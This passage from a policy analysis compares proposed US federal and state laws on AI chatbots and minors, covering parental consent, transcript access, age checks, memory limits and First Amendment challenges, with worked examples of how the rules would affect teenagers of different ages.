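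The markup also removed the bill's strongest means of enforcement. Markey's substitute would have let a parent or guardian sue for actual and punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had endorsed the bill in March, confirms in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that the committee removed this right and weakened other provisions. Markey separately agreed to drop a requirement that the FTC write rules under the law. Only the FTC and state attorneys general would now enforce the law. A right to sue would have done little directly for a child with no capable parent, but the threat of punitive damages might have made companies more careful with every child.

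The committee then approved the amended bill unanimously, according to the Office of Sen. Edward Markey (2026), so the members' disagreement about memory evidently did not extend to most of the bill's other provisions.

### Two bills that mix the approaches

The SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), by Senators Schiff and Curtis, supplied some of the company duties in the CHATBOT Act's committee text. The full SAFE KIDS Act goes further. According to Ripon Advance, it would require companies to assess risks before offering a chatbot to children and to undergo an independent safety audit every year, with a public summary. Companies could not advertise to children or let a chatbot mimic human emotions to isolate a child or foster unhealthy dependence. Much of this resembles California's Adam's Law.

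Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced the CHAT Act 2.0 on 30 July 2026. The bill sorts chatbots by intended purpose into educational, companion and health tiers, with stronger safeguards for riskier systems (Office of Sen. Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children*, 2026). These safeguards include limits on memory, risk assessments before release and professional supervision of therapeutic AI. The bill also requires age assurance, parental controls and an alert to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, and it bars chatbots from providing crisis counselling to minors. The tiers avoid treating a maths tutor like a companion chatbot, but teenagers don't always use a chatbot for its intended purpose, and one who confides in a maths tutor might have weaker protection.

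### The House's KIDS Act

The House asked much less of chatbot companies. Its package, the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), has a chatbot title called the SAFE BOTs Act. In the 22 June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), which House negotiators revised again before the vote, a company that knew or should have known that a user was under 17 would have to:

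- keep its chatbot from falsely claiming to be a licensed professional;
- disclose that the chatbot is AI at the first interaction and whenever the minor asks;
- give details of a crisis hotline when the minor raises suicide;
- have reasonable policies for advising a break after three hours of continuous use, and for addressing sexual exploitation and the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

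The package also orders a study of chatbots and minors' mental health, but it would take four years. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes the package as requiring parental controls for chatbots, but the chatbot title in the 22 June text contains no such requirement. The title also does not ban companion chatbots or limit chatbots' memory. Its suicide provisions would require roughly what OpenAI says ChatGPT already did for Adam Raine.

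The House passed the package on 29 June under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Stanciuc reports that this was the full House's first vote on children's online safety, after years in which such bills had passed the Senate and died in the House.

Several senators had already rejected the House bill. Blumenthal called the revised version "dead in the Senate" a week before the vote, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that others called the package "toothless". Blumenthal, Cantwell and Republican Marsha Blackburn objected that it lacked the Senate bill's duty of care for social media platforms, which would cover harms such as eating disorders and depression. The House bill instead required "reasonable policies" on a list of harms. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor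 at Catholic University, warned that companies could use the House bill to defend themselves in the lawsuits they already face.

Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the final version with Republican Brett Guthrie, defended it as a minimum that states could add to. Free-speech advocates thought even this version went too far. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argued that government may pursue people who misuse a service but may not redesign the service.

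Even if the House and Senate compromised on the duty of care, they would still have to choose between the House's short list of notices and policies for chatbots and the Senate's much more demanding bills.

| Bill | Main approach to minors | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban on companions | On the Senate calendar since May 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Limits on memory, advertising and design | Commerce Committee approval, 5 August 2026 |
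| SAFE KIDS Act | Risk assessments, audits and design limits | Referral to the Commerce Committee, June 2026 |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Safeguards that vary with a chatbot's purpose | Introduction, 30 July 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Notices, crisis details and company policies | House passage, 29 June 2026 |

No record of a further vote on any of the five bills had appeared by early December 2026. Like the CHATBOT Act, they will lapse if this Congress ends without passing them.

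### The reply from supporters of parental choice

A ban also takes chatbots away from children who were in no danger. Ambrose argues that lawmakers should address documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools, instead of copying ineffective measures from social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Under the GUARD Act, a shy 16-year-old who practiced conversations with an AI character would lose access to it even if their parents approved.

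The extent of this harm depends on how the law defines a companion. A ban that covered only dedicated companions would affect a small minority of teenagers, most of whom have already lost open-ended chat on Character.AI. If the ban also covered ChatGPT, it would take away the tool many teenagers use for schoolwork, which would make Ambrose's objection very strong.

A company also cannot exclude minors without finding out who the adults are. The GUARD Act explicitly requires this for every companion user. Markey's bill does not, because it uses the same knowledge standard as the CHATBOT Act as introduced and likewise says companies have no duty to verify age or collect new information about it. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Daly (2026) argues in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox* that Markey's bill would still lead companies to collect more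 data. Daly makes the same complaint about three other bills before the committee that week, presumably including Cruz's. In a post about the House bill that Roll Call quoted, Joe Mullin, also of the foundation, explained that companies that fear liability will want to identify teenagers before anyone sues.

Civil rights groups are divided over Markey's bill, according to SAN's *The privacy paradox*, and so are privacy advocates, since the Electronic Privacy Information Center supports it. Concern about age checks is a good reason to prefer the CHATBOT Act to the GUARD Act, but not to Markey's bill, because the CHATBOT Act and Markey's bill give companies the same incentive to check ages.

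Congress could avoid the problem by imposing duties that cover users of every age, as the GUARD Act does with its notice at the start of each conversation. That works well for a notice, but taking memory and notifications away from adults to protect children would be much harder to justify.

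## The case against mandatory consent and monitoring

Civil-liberties groups object to the pressure on companies to check ages and to the consent and monitoring rules that set the CHATBOT Act apart from Markey's bill. In its letter *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the Commerce Committee to reject both bills and write a privacy law for users of every age. According to the CADE Project's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-rights and technology nonprofit, calls the CHATBOT Act less restrictive than the GUARD Act but prefers Markey's approach. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, asks Congress in *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* to encourage parental controls instead of punishing companies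 that build them differently.

### A children's rule for teenagers

COPPA's parental consent rule stops at 13, and the CHATBOT Act would extend it to 17-year-olds. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, notes that no such rule applies when a 17-year-old borrows a library book, reads a newspaper online or types a question into Google. Mullin sees no reason to require permission when the same teenager asks an AI assistant the same question. In Mullin's view, the bill also reverses COPPA's purpose. Congress wrote COPPA to limit what websites collect from children without their parents' approval, but a company that has to identify teenagers and their parents will probably collect more.

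The sponsors reply that parents cannot guide what they don't know about. Curtis told the committee that the digital world was changing faster than parents could keep up, according to his office. The lawsuits support the sponsors' reply better than this general complaint about technology does, because the best-known ones concern teenagers, whom COPPA's consent rule did not cover.

Mullin's comparison with a library fits a teenager who asks a chatbot how photosynthesis works, but it fits less well when a teenager has confided in the same character every night for three months, which no library book allows. The bill treats both uses alike because its consent rule depends on having an account, not on how the teenager uses it.

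The sponsors also stress that family accounts are optional for teenagers. Mullin answers that every family would still have to go through the consent process, which is true if a teenager wants an account and the company knows their age. But EFF overstates the rule when it describes consent as a condition of using a chatbot at all, because the introduced text would let a teenager use one without signing in if the company allowed it. Mullin also exaggerates in arguing that the bill treats a high school senior like an elementary school pupil. A child under 13 would need a family account, while a senior's parent could consent once and do no monitoring afterward.

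Congress could answer much of this objection by relaxing the rules as minors get older. California's new law loosens its memory limits at 16, but the CHATBOT Act as introduced applies the same rules to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old.

### Transcripts and teenagers' privacy

The conversation record in a family account is harder to defend. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether something her stepfather does counts as abuse, whether she might be gay, or where she can get a pregnancy test. A parent with a family account could read all of these questions, and the parent who reads the one about abuse might be the stepfather or his spouse. The bill as introduced makes no exception for a parent whom the child accuses of abuse, and it does not expressly require the company to tell the teenager that a parent can read the conversation.

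Some teenagers would respond to mandatory consent and monitoring by not asking chatbots for advice. In the survey by McBain, Cantor and colleagues, most of the young people who had sought a chatbot's advice when distressed had told nobody. That is a reason to want parents informed, but some may have turned to a chatbot because they could keep it secret. The survey cannot show how many would have gone to an adult instead if a parent could have read their questions.

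EFF is also concerned about theft. Mullin calls the records a "valuable vault" that would attract hackers, identity thieves and people seeking evidence in civil lawsuits, and warns that someone could also gain access to them through a compromised account or a family dispute. CDT raises a similar concern about children under 13, whose most private conversations companies might have to keep.

EFF calls this record "permanent", but the bill sets no retention period, so a company would have to guess how far back a "full record" must go. Companies already store many conversations so that users can return to them, and the bill would give parents access to those archives rather than create them. It might also stop a teenager from deleting a conversation, since that would leave the record incomplete.

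EFF is right that the bill does little to protect the record. Section 7(c) of the U.S. Senate text limits how long a company may keep personal data that it "voluntarily collects" to comply with the law. A company might struggle to apply that limit to a record the law requires it to provide. The memory control would not help either, because it only deletes messages from what the chatbot uses to write replies, so the parent could still read them.

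The sponsors respond that oversight requires access. In his remarks at the markup, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz said that family accounts would "ensure parents can oversee their child's activity". But the committee text also adds an alert to parents when a minor with a family account is suicidal. That alert weakens the case for a full transcript because it would give parents the most urgent information without everything else their child had written. OpenAI already sends alerts without showing parents the conversation, and Meta adds a list of topics.

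Supporters could fairly reply that an alert works only if the company recognises the danger, and a teenager can become attached to a chatbot over months without sending a single message that triggers one. But a weekly summary of the hours spent and the characters used would reveal much of this while keeping the conversations private. A full record of conversations is reasonable for a nine-year-old, but the sponsors have not given a good enough reason for Congress to make every company offer one for a 16-year-old.

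### Would companies have to check everyone's age?

The civil-liberties groups agree that companies would check ages even though the bill says they need not. EFF expects some to ask for government identification and others to scan faces. The Reason Foundation notes that penalties could exceed $50,000 per violation, which would make thorough checks the safest legal choice. CCIA (2026), the technology trade group that opposed the bill before the markup, told the committee that companies could not reliably limit their liability without such checks.

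The sponsors can cite section 7(b), which says the bill does not require companies to verify age. Because the bill does not oblige a company to ask users their age, the FTC could not easily argue that the company should have known a user's age because it could have asked. The agency would have to show that information the company already had indicated that the user was a minor.

CCIA also fears that regulators could use statistics about a service's whole user base to infer that the company knew a particular user was a child or teen. Section 7(a) makes that unlikely because it requires regulators to consider whether a reasonable person would have known that "the individual" was a child or teen.

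However, section 7(b) is not a safe harbour, because section 2(6) also counts implied knowledge. A company that never checked ages could still be liable if users' conversations revealed that they were minors. A company could face a large penalty for overlooking a teenager, but the bill has none for mistaking an adult for one. A cautious company would therefore look for signs of age in everybody's conversations and treat users as minors when in doubt.

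The bill as introduced contradicts the Reason Foundation's claim that adults "would be required to surrender sensitive identifying information". A company could estimate ages from data it already has, as OpenAI does, and ask for a selfie or a document only from adults who dispute the result. The number of adults affected would depend on how often the estimates are wrong.

CDT is right that the bill gives an adult whom a company has mistaken for a minor no way to contest the closure of their account. Getting a parent's permission would not be a realistic remedy for a 30-year-old whom a chatbot company took for 16. OpenAI offers a way to contest the mistake through Persona, but the bill would not require other companies to do the same.

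The bill also requires a separate check on the parent whenever the company knows that a user is a teenager. Under Section 4(c), the company need not demand government identification, but it must use a method that COPPA accepts. A card payment or a video call may show that the person is an adult, but it is weaker evidence that they are the teenager's parent. The Reason Foundation reasonably calls the bill vague on this point.

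Any check creates data that someone could steal, and EFF cites several breaches at companies that verify ages. The limits in section 7(c) reduce the risk, but someone may still steal the data before a company deletes it.

CCIA wants to remove implied knowledge from the bill and leave only actual knowledge. That would relieve most of the pressure to check ages, but it would also let companies rely on false birth dates. CDT makes a milder request, supporting Markey's bill, which uses the same knowledge standard as the CHATBOT Act, while urging senators to "calibrate" that standard further. Because the two bills share the standard, the consent rule and the parent-managed accounts must also be part of why CDT prefers Markey's bill.

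Both the prediction of universal identity checks and the sponsors' assurance are overstated. Large companies would probably estimate every user's age, as some already do. Smaller companies without an age-estimation system might find it cheaper to ask for documents or turn away anyone who seemed young.

### Would the bill freeze product design?

The Reason Foundation argues that the bill would "freeze product design at enactment" by assuming that one arrangement of accounts, consent and settings suits every chatbot. CCIA likewise wants flexible rules based on outcomes and parental tools that fit the risks of each service.

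The sponsors have a better answer to this objection than to the complaint about transcripts. The bill lists what parents must be able to control and mostly lets companies decide how to provide that control. Nothing in the introduced text prevents a company from adding controls for new features. The more likely problem is that a company could comply fully without giving parents any control over what teenagers are using in 2030.

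The locked settings for teenagers without a family account are more rigid, since a parent cannot change any of them without also gaining access to the teenager's conversations. Congress could fix this by letting parents change a setting without getting that access.

In its letter, CCIA also questions the bill's scope, which could matter more than any of the settings. It says recent revisions removed the "primary function" limit, which had confined the bill to services that mainly provide a chatbot. The letter is dated 3 August, two days before the committee approved its text, so the change may not have survived. If it did, the bill could reach assistants inside search engines, messaging apps or social networks. CCIA warns of restrictions on music and news recommendations. Those seem unlikely for recommendation systems that don't hold conversations, but the broader worry is sound, because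 a consent rule becomes harder to defend in court as it covers more ordinary services.

### Minors and the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects the rights to speak and to receive speech, and minors have both. As EFF reminds the committee, the Supreme Court has held that minors are entitled to "a significant measure" of its protection. The amendment restricts both Congress and the states, so rulings on state laws are a useful guide to how courts would treat a federal one.

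Whether the law would survive a challenge depends largely on how strictly a court examines it. Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must then show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive effective means, and few laws pass this test. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy because it requires only an important interest and a law that does not burden much more speech than necessary.

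*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the leading case for the bill's opponents. California had restricted the sale of violent video games to minors, though parents could still buy the games for them. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down. Calvert (2026) explains in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* that the Court required a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, and that a correlation was not enough. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, was also sceptical of laws that require a parent's permission before a child can receive speech. He wrote that such laws impose the government's authority, subject to a parental veto, more than they enforce that of parents.

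Supporters of regulation prefer *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the Texas age-verification law for pornography sites. Justice Clarence Thomas held that the state could require adults to prove their age because it was important to shield children from sexually explicit content, according to KAXE's *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect* (2025). *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, from the America First Policy Institute, a listed supporter of the CHATBOT Act, argues that the decision's reasoning extends well beyond pornography. That reading is optimistic because, although minors have no right to material that is obscene for them, they have a right to most of what a chatbot tells them about history, health or politics.

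### What courts have done with consent laws

Until recently, technology companies usually won these cases. Judges blocked consent laws for social media in Arkansas, Louisiana and Georgia after challenges by NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok. Goldman's *Courts Enjoin Internet Censorship Laws in Louisana and Arkansas* quotes the Louisiana decision, in which the judge found the law largely redundant because parental controls already existed and the state could have encouraged parents to use them. A company challenging the CHATBOT Act could make the same argument by pointing to the controls that OpenAI, Meta and Google have built since 2025.

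One exception to this pattern is Ohio's law requiring a parent's verifiable consent before someone under 16 can open a social media account, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reinstated on 18 June 2026. According to Judge Eric Clay's lead opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), Ohio defended the law as a way to regulate contracts with minors. Congress could defend the CHATBOT Act similarly, since the Act's consent rule for teenagers applies when they create an account.

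Calvert, who thinks the decision was wrong, explains how Clay reached it despite *Brown*. Clay applied strict scrutiny but accepted research that linked social media to depression and poor body image without proving direct causation. He distinguished *Brown*, which concerned video games, because Ohio was addressing the general effects of social media rather than one kind of content. Clay also doubted that existing parental tools were an adequate alternative, because parents may not know which new platforms their children have joined, and this reasoning applies almost as well to chatbots.

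The ruling is still a weak precedent. The judges split 2–1, and Judge Alice Batchelder agreed with the result but wrote separately. She and Clay agreed that NetChoice could not assert the rights of its members' young users, because the companies profit from those users' attention. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented, finding that NetChoice could assert those rights and that the law failed under *Brown*. NetChoice indicated that it would appeal (So, 2026, *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent*).

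Later that month, federal judge John Gerrard in Nebraska blocked the state's age-verification and parental-consent rules for social media as probable violations of the First Amendment. But he left in place a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a minor's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The dashboard is the closest match in these cases to the CHATBOT Act's conversation record.

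The Supreme Court has twice let states enforce parental consent laws while lawsuits over them continue. In August 2025 it allowed Mississippi to require age checks and parental consent for social media. No justice dissented, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025) reported. On 6 July 2026 the Court, without giving reasons, let Texas enforce a law that requires app stores to verify every user's age and to get a parent's consent before a minor downloads most apps.

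The Texas law is much broader than the CHATBOT Act, covering library and news apps and presumably chatbot apps too. NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) called the order allowing enforcement during the lawsuit at least a tentative signal in the law's favour. If the courts uphold the law, the CHATBOT Act's narrower consent rule should survive a challenge too. But such an order doesn't reliably predict the final result, as Kavanaugh's opinion in the Mississippi case shows.

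Design rules have also had some success in court. On 5 August 2026, the day the Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on personalised feeds for minors. TikTok, Meta and YouTube had argued that the law burdened their speech and their users', according to Davila (2026) in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that the judge saw the feeds as reflecting users' own interests rather than as the platforms' speech. A badge for daily use or a push notification looks at least as far removed from speech as a feed does, but a chatbot's answer to a question does not.

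### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

No court appeared to have resolved this by August 2026. The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in Garcia's lawsuit. Character.AI's maker argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output and barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive it, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. The parties later settled, so no appeals court will rule on the question in that case.

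Free-speech advocates attacked the first half of that ruling. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, or FIRE, argued in a brief that this part broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new technology. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called it a mistake, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) described it as contrary to law and logic. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* includes the argument that a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders if their output had no protection.

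The second half of Conway's ruling matters more for a consent law. If teenagers have a right to receive what a chatbot produces, a rule restricting their access to an account burdens that right, whether or not the output is the chatbot's or its maker's speech. Conway's approach also conflicts with the Ohio decision on who may assert that right. In her court a chatbot company could rely on its users' rights, but in the Sixth Circuit it might need a teenager to join the lawsuit.

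### How the bill would fare

Committee staff wanted to write a law that courts would not strike down. The introduced text mostly reflects that aim, because it leaves chatbots free to discuss any subject. The committee then added duties about what chatbots say to minors, which will be harder to defend if courts decide that a chatbot's output is speech.

| Part of the bill | Most relevant rulings | Prospects |
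|---|---|---|
| Parents' access to conversations | Nebraska dashboard left in force | Good |
| Limits on rewards, notifications and time | California feed law left in force | Fairly good |
| Duty to prevent obscene content for minors | *Paxton* | Good |
| Duty on suicide content | *Garcia* left the main question open | Depends on the wording |
| Parental consent for teenagers | Upheld in Ohio, blocked in Nebraska and Louisiana | Uncertain |

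A duty not to materially assist a suicide is narrow and would probably survive a legal challenge. Cruz's phrase, "facilitating suicidal ideation", could cover a discussion of *Romeo and Juliet*, and a company trying to avoid liability might block far more than lawmakers intended.

The consent rule is the part of the bill most vulnerable to a legal challenge. It would apply until age 18, two years longer than Ohio's rule, and would cover a teenager's questions about homework and elections as well as romantic role-play. The government may have to prove a direct causal link, and a challenger could cite the National Science Foundation study the bill orders as a sign that this link has not been established. In the rule's defence, it does not apply to signed-out use and accepts any reasonable method of consent. The lawsuits also support a mandatory rule, since they describe parents who did not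 know enough to use a voluntary control.

Opponents could choose where to sue, and would probably avoid the Sixth Circuit and the Fifth, which reinstated the Texas law. If a court struck down only the consent rule, as in Nebraska, parents could keep the power to read conversations, the part that troubles EFF most. The bill would take effect a year after enactment, so the Supreme Court might rule on the Texas or Ohio law before any company had to ask a parent for consent.

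## What the bill would add

Much of the CHATBOT Act would legally require settings that some companies already offer, but a few of its requirements are found neither in most products nor in California's SB 243. The table uses the bill's text as introduced, except for the duties on suicide and sexual content, which come from the committee text.

| Provision | The bill | Typical company practice | SB 243 | Effect of the bill |
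|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental consent | Required for a teen's account; a child needs a family account | None for teens; Google requires it for children | None | New |
| Default settings | Strictest level; locked for teens without a family account | Content filters on, but many other features on too | Break reminders on | New |
| Time limits | Parent can set one; the default has no stated length | Optional | None | Makes a voluntary practice compulsory |
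| Transcript access | Full record for a parent with a family account | Topics, activity reports or safety alerts | None | New |
| Memory limits | Parent with a family account sets them | Some companies offer an off switch | None | Makes a voluntary practice compulsory |
| Suicide response | Reasonable efforts not to assist; crisis referral; alert to a parent with a family account | Crisis referral; some alerts to supervising parents | Published protocol and crisis referral for all ages | Makes a voluntary practice compulsory |
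| Sexual content | Reasonable efforts to keep obscene content from minors | Filters on sexual role-play | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct urging | Makes a voluntary practice compulsory |
| Advertising | No targeting based on a known minor's data | OpenAI shows teens no advertisements | None | Makes a voluntary practice compulsory |
| Age checks | None required, but implied knowledge counts | Estimates based on behaviour | None required; duties apply to known minors | Weaker than state law |
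| Remedies | FTC and state lawsuits | None | Injured people can sue | Weaker than state law |

SB 243 is only a temporary benchmark for the bill, whose duties would not begin until December 2027 even if it became law in December 2026. By then Adam's Law, with its one-hour sessions and two-hour daily limit, should have replaced SB 243's protections for known minors. The bill is weaker on age checks than Adam's Law and Colorado's statute, but not than SB 243, which also does not require companies to establish anyone's age.

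Texas's app store law is already close to the bill's consent rule. It requires a parent's permission before a minor downloads most apps, although a teenager can still open a chatbot in a web browser.

As the Senate Commerce Committee describes it, the bill would restrict sexual text as well as images, whereas SB 243 mainly covers images. But the bill is narrower than SB 243 in another way, because it would restrict only obscene material. Courts reserve that term for material that, among other things, lacks serious artistic or other value, which excludes much sexually explicit material and nearly all romantic conversation. Unless the committee text defines "obscene" more broadly for minors, a chatbot could repeatedly tell a 14-year-old that it loved her without breaking this rule.

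The advertising rule is less strict than OpenAI's current practice of not showing advertisements to teenagers. It would allow those advertisements as long as the company didn't use teenagers' personal data to target them. The introduced text would also let a company process a minor's data to measure how well an advertisement performed.

### An 11-year-old with a general-purpose assistant

Suppose a mother in Ohio has switched on Gemini for her 11-year-old daughter, who uses it through a supervised account. The daughter would keep the chatbot when the law took effect, as long as Google had converted the supervised account into a family account by then. The main change would be that Google had to give her mother a full record of the conversations, tools for analysing it, a control for the chatbot's memory, and alerts when her daughter tried to get round a setting. Every control would start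 at its strictest level, and the mother could relax any she thought excessive.

Suppose the girl instead uses ChatGPT and enters a false birth date. OpenAI does not accept children under 13. If it knew her age, it would have to close her account unless she had a family account, which OpenAI would first have to decide to offer to children. But it may never learn her age, because its age-prediction system only separates minors from adults and does not distinguish an 11-year-old from a 15-year-old.

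In the U.S. Senate text, the family account rule applies when a company knows that a user is a child, and the consent rule applies when it knows that a user is a teen. This leaves a gap when a company estimates that a user is under 18 but can't tell which group the user belongs to. The advertising ban avoids the problem because it protects anyone the company knows "is a child or teen". A court would probably not let a company escape the other two rules by keeping its estimates vague, but Congress could remove the doubt by treating any minor of uncertain age as a teen. OpenAI, for example, would then have to contact a parent, who might well say that the user is 11 and therefore covered by the family account rule.

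The bill as introduced exempts a chatbot whose replies are limited to an educational product that mainly provides instruction, so a family could avoid the bill by choosing one. It is unclear whether a maths tutor that also consoled a student about a bad mark would qualify. California may be stricter. Before SB 243 passed, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that "study buddy" chatbots could count as companions if they supported students emotionally and kept up a continuing dialogue.

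### A 15-year-old whose parent only consents

If a 15-year-old had been using ChatGPT without a linked parent account for a year, OpenAI would have to get a parent's consent by the day the law took effect or close his account. The introduced text requires a company to notify a parent when a teenager tries to open a new account, but it doesn't require a warning before the company closes an existing one. If OpenAI emailed the boy's father and the message went to spam, the boy could lose his account even though neither of them had chosen to close it. He would then have 90 days to request a copy of his data.

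If his father does see the email and consents, but doesn't want a family account, the boy can keep using ChatGPT with a time limit, a label identifying it as AI, and notifications, rewards, payments and unprompted messages switched off. Neither he nor his father can change these settings.

The rule on unprompted messages could be hard to apply to scheduled ones. It would disable any output "not in response to the input of a user," but the bill doesn't explain whether one instruction can cover a whole week. If a boy asks on Sunday for a vocabulary quiz at seven every morning, Thursday's quiz arrives because of what he typed on Sunday, but he has not asked for it again.

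Supporters and critics both overstate what the bill would lock. The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary (2026) says that, for unconnected teen accounts, "the safeguard account features would be fixed at the most protective settings". The Reason Foundation objects that the bill would lock default settings at their most restrictive privacy and safety levels. But the bill would not lock memory, arguably the most important privacy setting, so ChatGPT could keep using what a teen told it months ago.

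If his father opened a family account and never looked at it again, the memory control would start at its strictest preset. The boy would then have more protection from the company's use of his past conversations, but his father would be able to read them. A parent could not choose that protection without also getting access to the conversations.

If the committee text matches Cruz's remarks, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the father would also get no alert if his son became suicidal, because he has no family account. OpenAI would probably have the father's contact details, because it would have used them to obtain his consent and must let him withdraw it. Congress could require an alert to any parent who has consented, without giving that parent any transcripts. The Office of Senator John Curtis describes the alert duty without limiting it to family accounts, so the committee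 text may already require this.

### A 16-year-old in California on a companion app

This user talks every evening to a character on a companion app that still admits teenagers. SB 243 already entitles her to AI disclosures, break reminders and crisis referrals. She can sue if a violation causes her an "injury in fact", which is the test for bringing a claim according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*.

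She would have much more protection by the time the federal law took effect. Adam's Law was one of 13 laws on children and technology that Newsom signed in September (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). It limits her time on the app and requires the app to take reasonable measures to avoid simulating romantic interest or encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support. If California's rules stayed in force alongside the federal ones, the federal law would add little to the limits on how the character may treat her.

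She would notice the difference in the consent rules. Adam's Law lets her use the app without her parents' knowledge, within limits that only a parent can relax. The CHATBOT Act would require the app to close her account on the day the law took effect unless a parent had approved the account. If she has kept the relationship secret, she may have to choose between telling her parents and losing the character. Some parents would learn of an attachment they ought to know about, but some teenagers would lie about their age and open another account.

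If her parents opened a family account, they could also read her conversations with the character. They would get an alert if she tried to bypass a setting and, under the committee text, if she became suicidal. That last requirement would be stricter than Adam's Law, which would let the company offer her a crisis line instead of alerting her parents.

A minor in California would have two time limits, and the company running the app would have to apply the shorter one. If the company set the federal default at 45 minutes a day, California's two-hour limit would no longer affect her unless her parents opened a family account and raised the federal limit. If the company set the default at four hours, the federal limit would have no effect because California's is shorter.

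As introduced, the CHATBOT Act would give parents no right to sue similar to the one in California's SB 243. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) warned companies about "potentially steep damages" under the California law. The FTC could seek penalties from companies under the federal bill, but a California family would have to rely on state law for compensation or hope that a state attorney general won some on its behalf.

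The federal rules would do much more for a 16-year-old in one of the 38 states that had no companion chatbot law in September 2026. In most of those states, the bill's locked settings would be the first statutory limits on how a companion app could keep a teenager talking.

### A 14-year-old in a social network or signed out

As introduced, the bill covers a service only if providing a chatbot is its "primary function". Instagram's is presumably sharing photos and videos, so the bill would change nothing for a 14-year-old who uses Meta AI inside Instagram. His parents would still have whatever supervision tools Meta chose to offer, and the proposed settlement with the attorneys general would limit his time on Instagram if a court approved it.

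The same assistant in Meta's stand-alone AI app would almost certainly be covered. If he tried to open an account there, Meta would have to contact a parent first, but he could avoid that by going back to Instagram and asking the same question there. Other products would be harder to classify because the bill doesn't specify whether to judge a product's primary function by how people spend their time on it, how it earns money or how the company advertises it.

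This gap is much smaller in California because the state's definition depends on what a chatbot can do. Crowell & Moring read the bill that became SB 243 as potentially covering a chatbot meant mainly for business if people could also use it for an "ancillary" social purpose.

If CCIA is right about the recent revisions, the committee may already have removed the "primary function" test. Removing it would not be enough to bring the 14-year-old under the consent rule. Under the introduced text, people are users only if they signed up to access the chatbot, and he joined Instagram to see his friends' photos. Unless the committee also rewrote that definition, Meta could argue that he was never a user of its chatbot.

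Congress could define a user as anyone who talks to the chatbot, but it would then have to decide what happens when a parent refuses consent. It could require Meta to switch off the assistant and let the child keep using Instagram, which seems sensible. If a refusal closed the whole account, the law would in effect require parental consent for social media.

If the boy instead uses a general-purpose assistant in a browser without signing in, the consent rule doesn't apply, because he isn't creating an account. The ban on targeted advertising doesn't apply either, because it protects only a "user". He would have no time limit, since the locked settings belong to accounts. A signed-out chatbot may remember little about him and have no way to send him notifications, so he is less likely to come to confide in it, but his parents would have no record that he had used it.

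A child under 13 is better protected, because the family account rule covers any "individual" the company knows to be a child, whether or not that person has an account. But a chatbot website that never offered accounts might fall outside the bill entirely, because the bill defines a covered service as one that provides a chatbot "to users", and a user as someone with an account or profile. A court could reject that literal reading as absurd, but replacing "users" with "individuals" would remove the ambiguity.

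The bill may also leave a gap in schools. It covers "public-facing" services, which may not include a chatbot that a district licenses for its own pupils. Excluding such a chatbot may be sensible if teachers supervise its use in class, but less so if pupils can also use it at home without supervision.

The duties the committee added on suicide and obscene content may cover more minors than the account rules do. The official descriptions refer to children, teens and minors, not to account holders. If the bill's text does the same, a signed-out 14-year-old who wrote that he wanted to die would get a crisis referral, as long as the company knew or should have known he was a minor.

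### How long is the "most protective" time limit?

The bill would require every default to be the most protective option, but reading this to require a default time limit of zero, the strictest option, would make consent pointless. That reading also fits poorly with the bill's wording, which calls for the most protective control "with respect to the use" of the chatbot and so implies some use.

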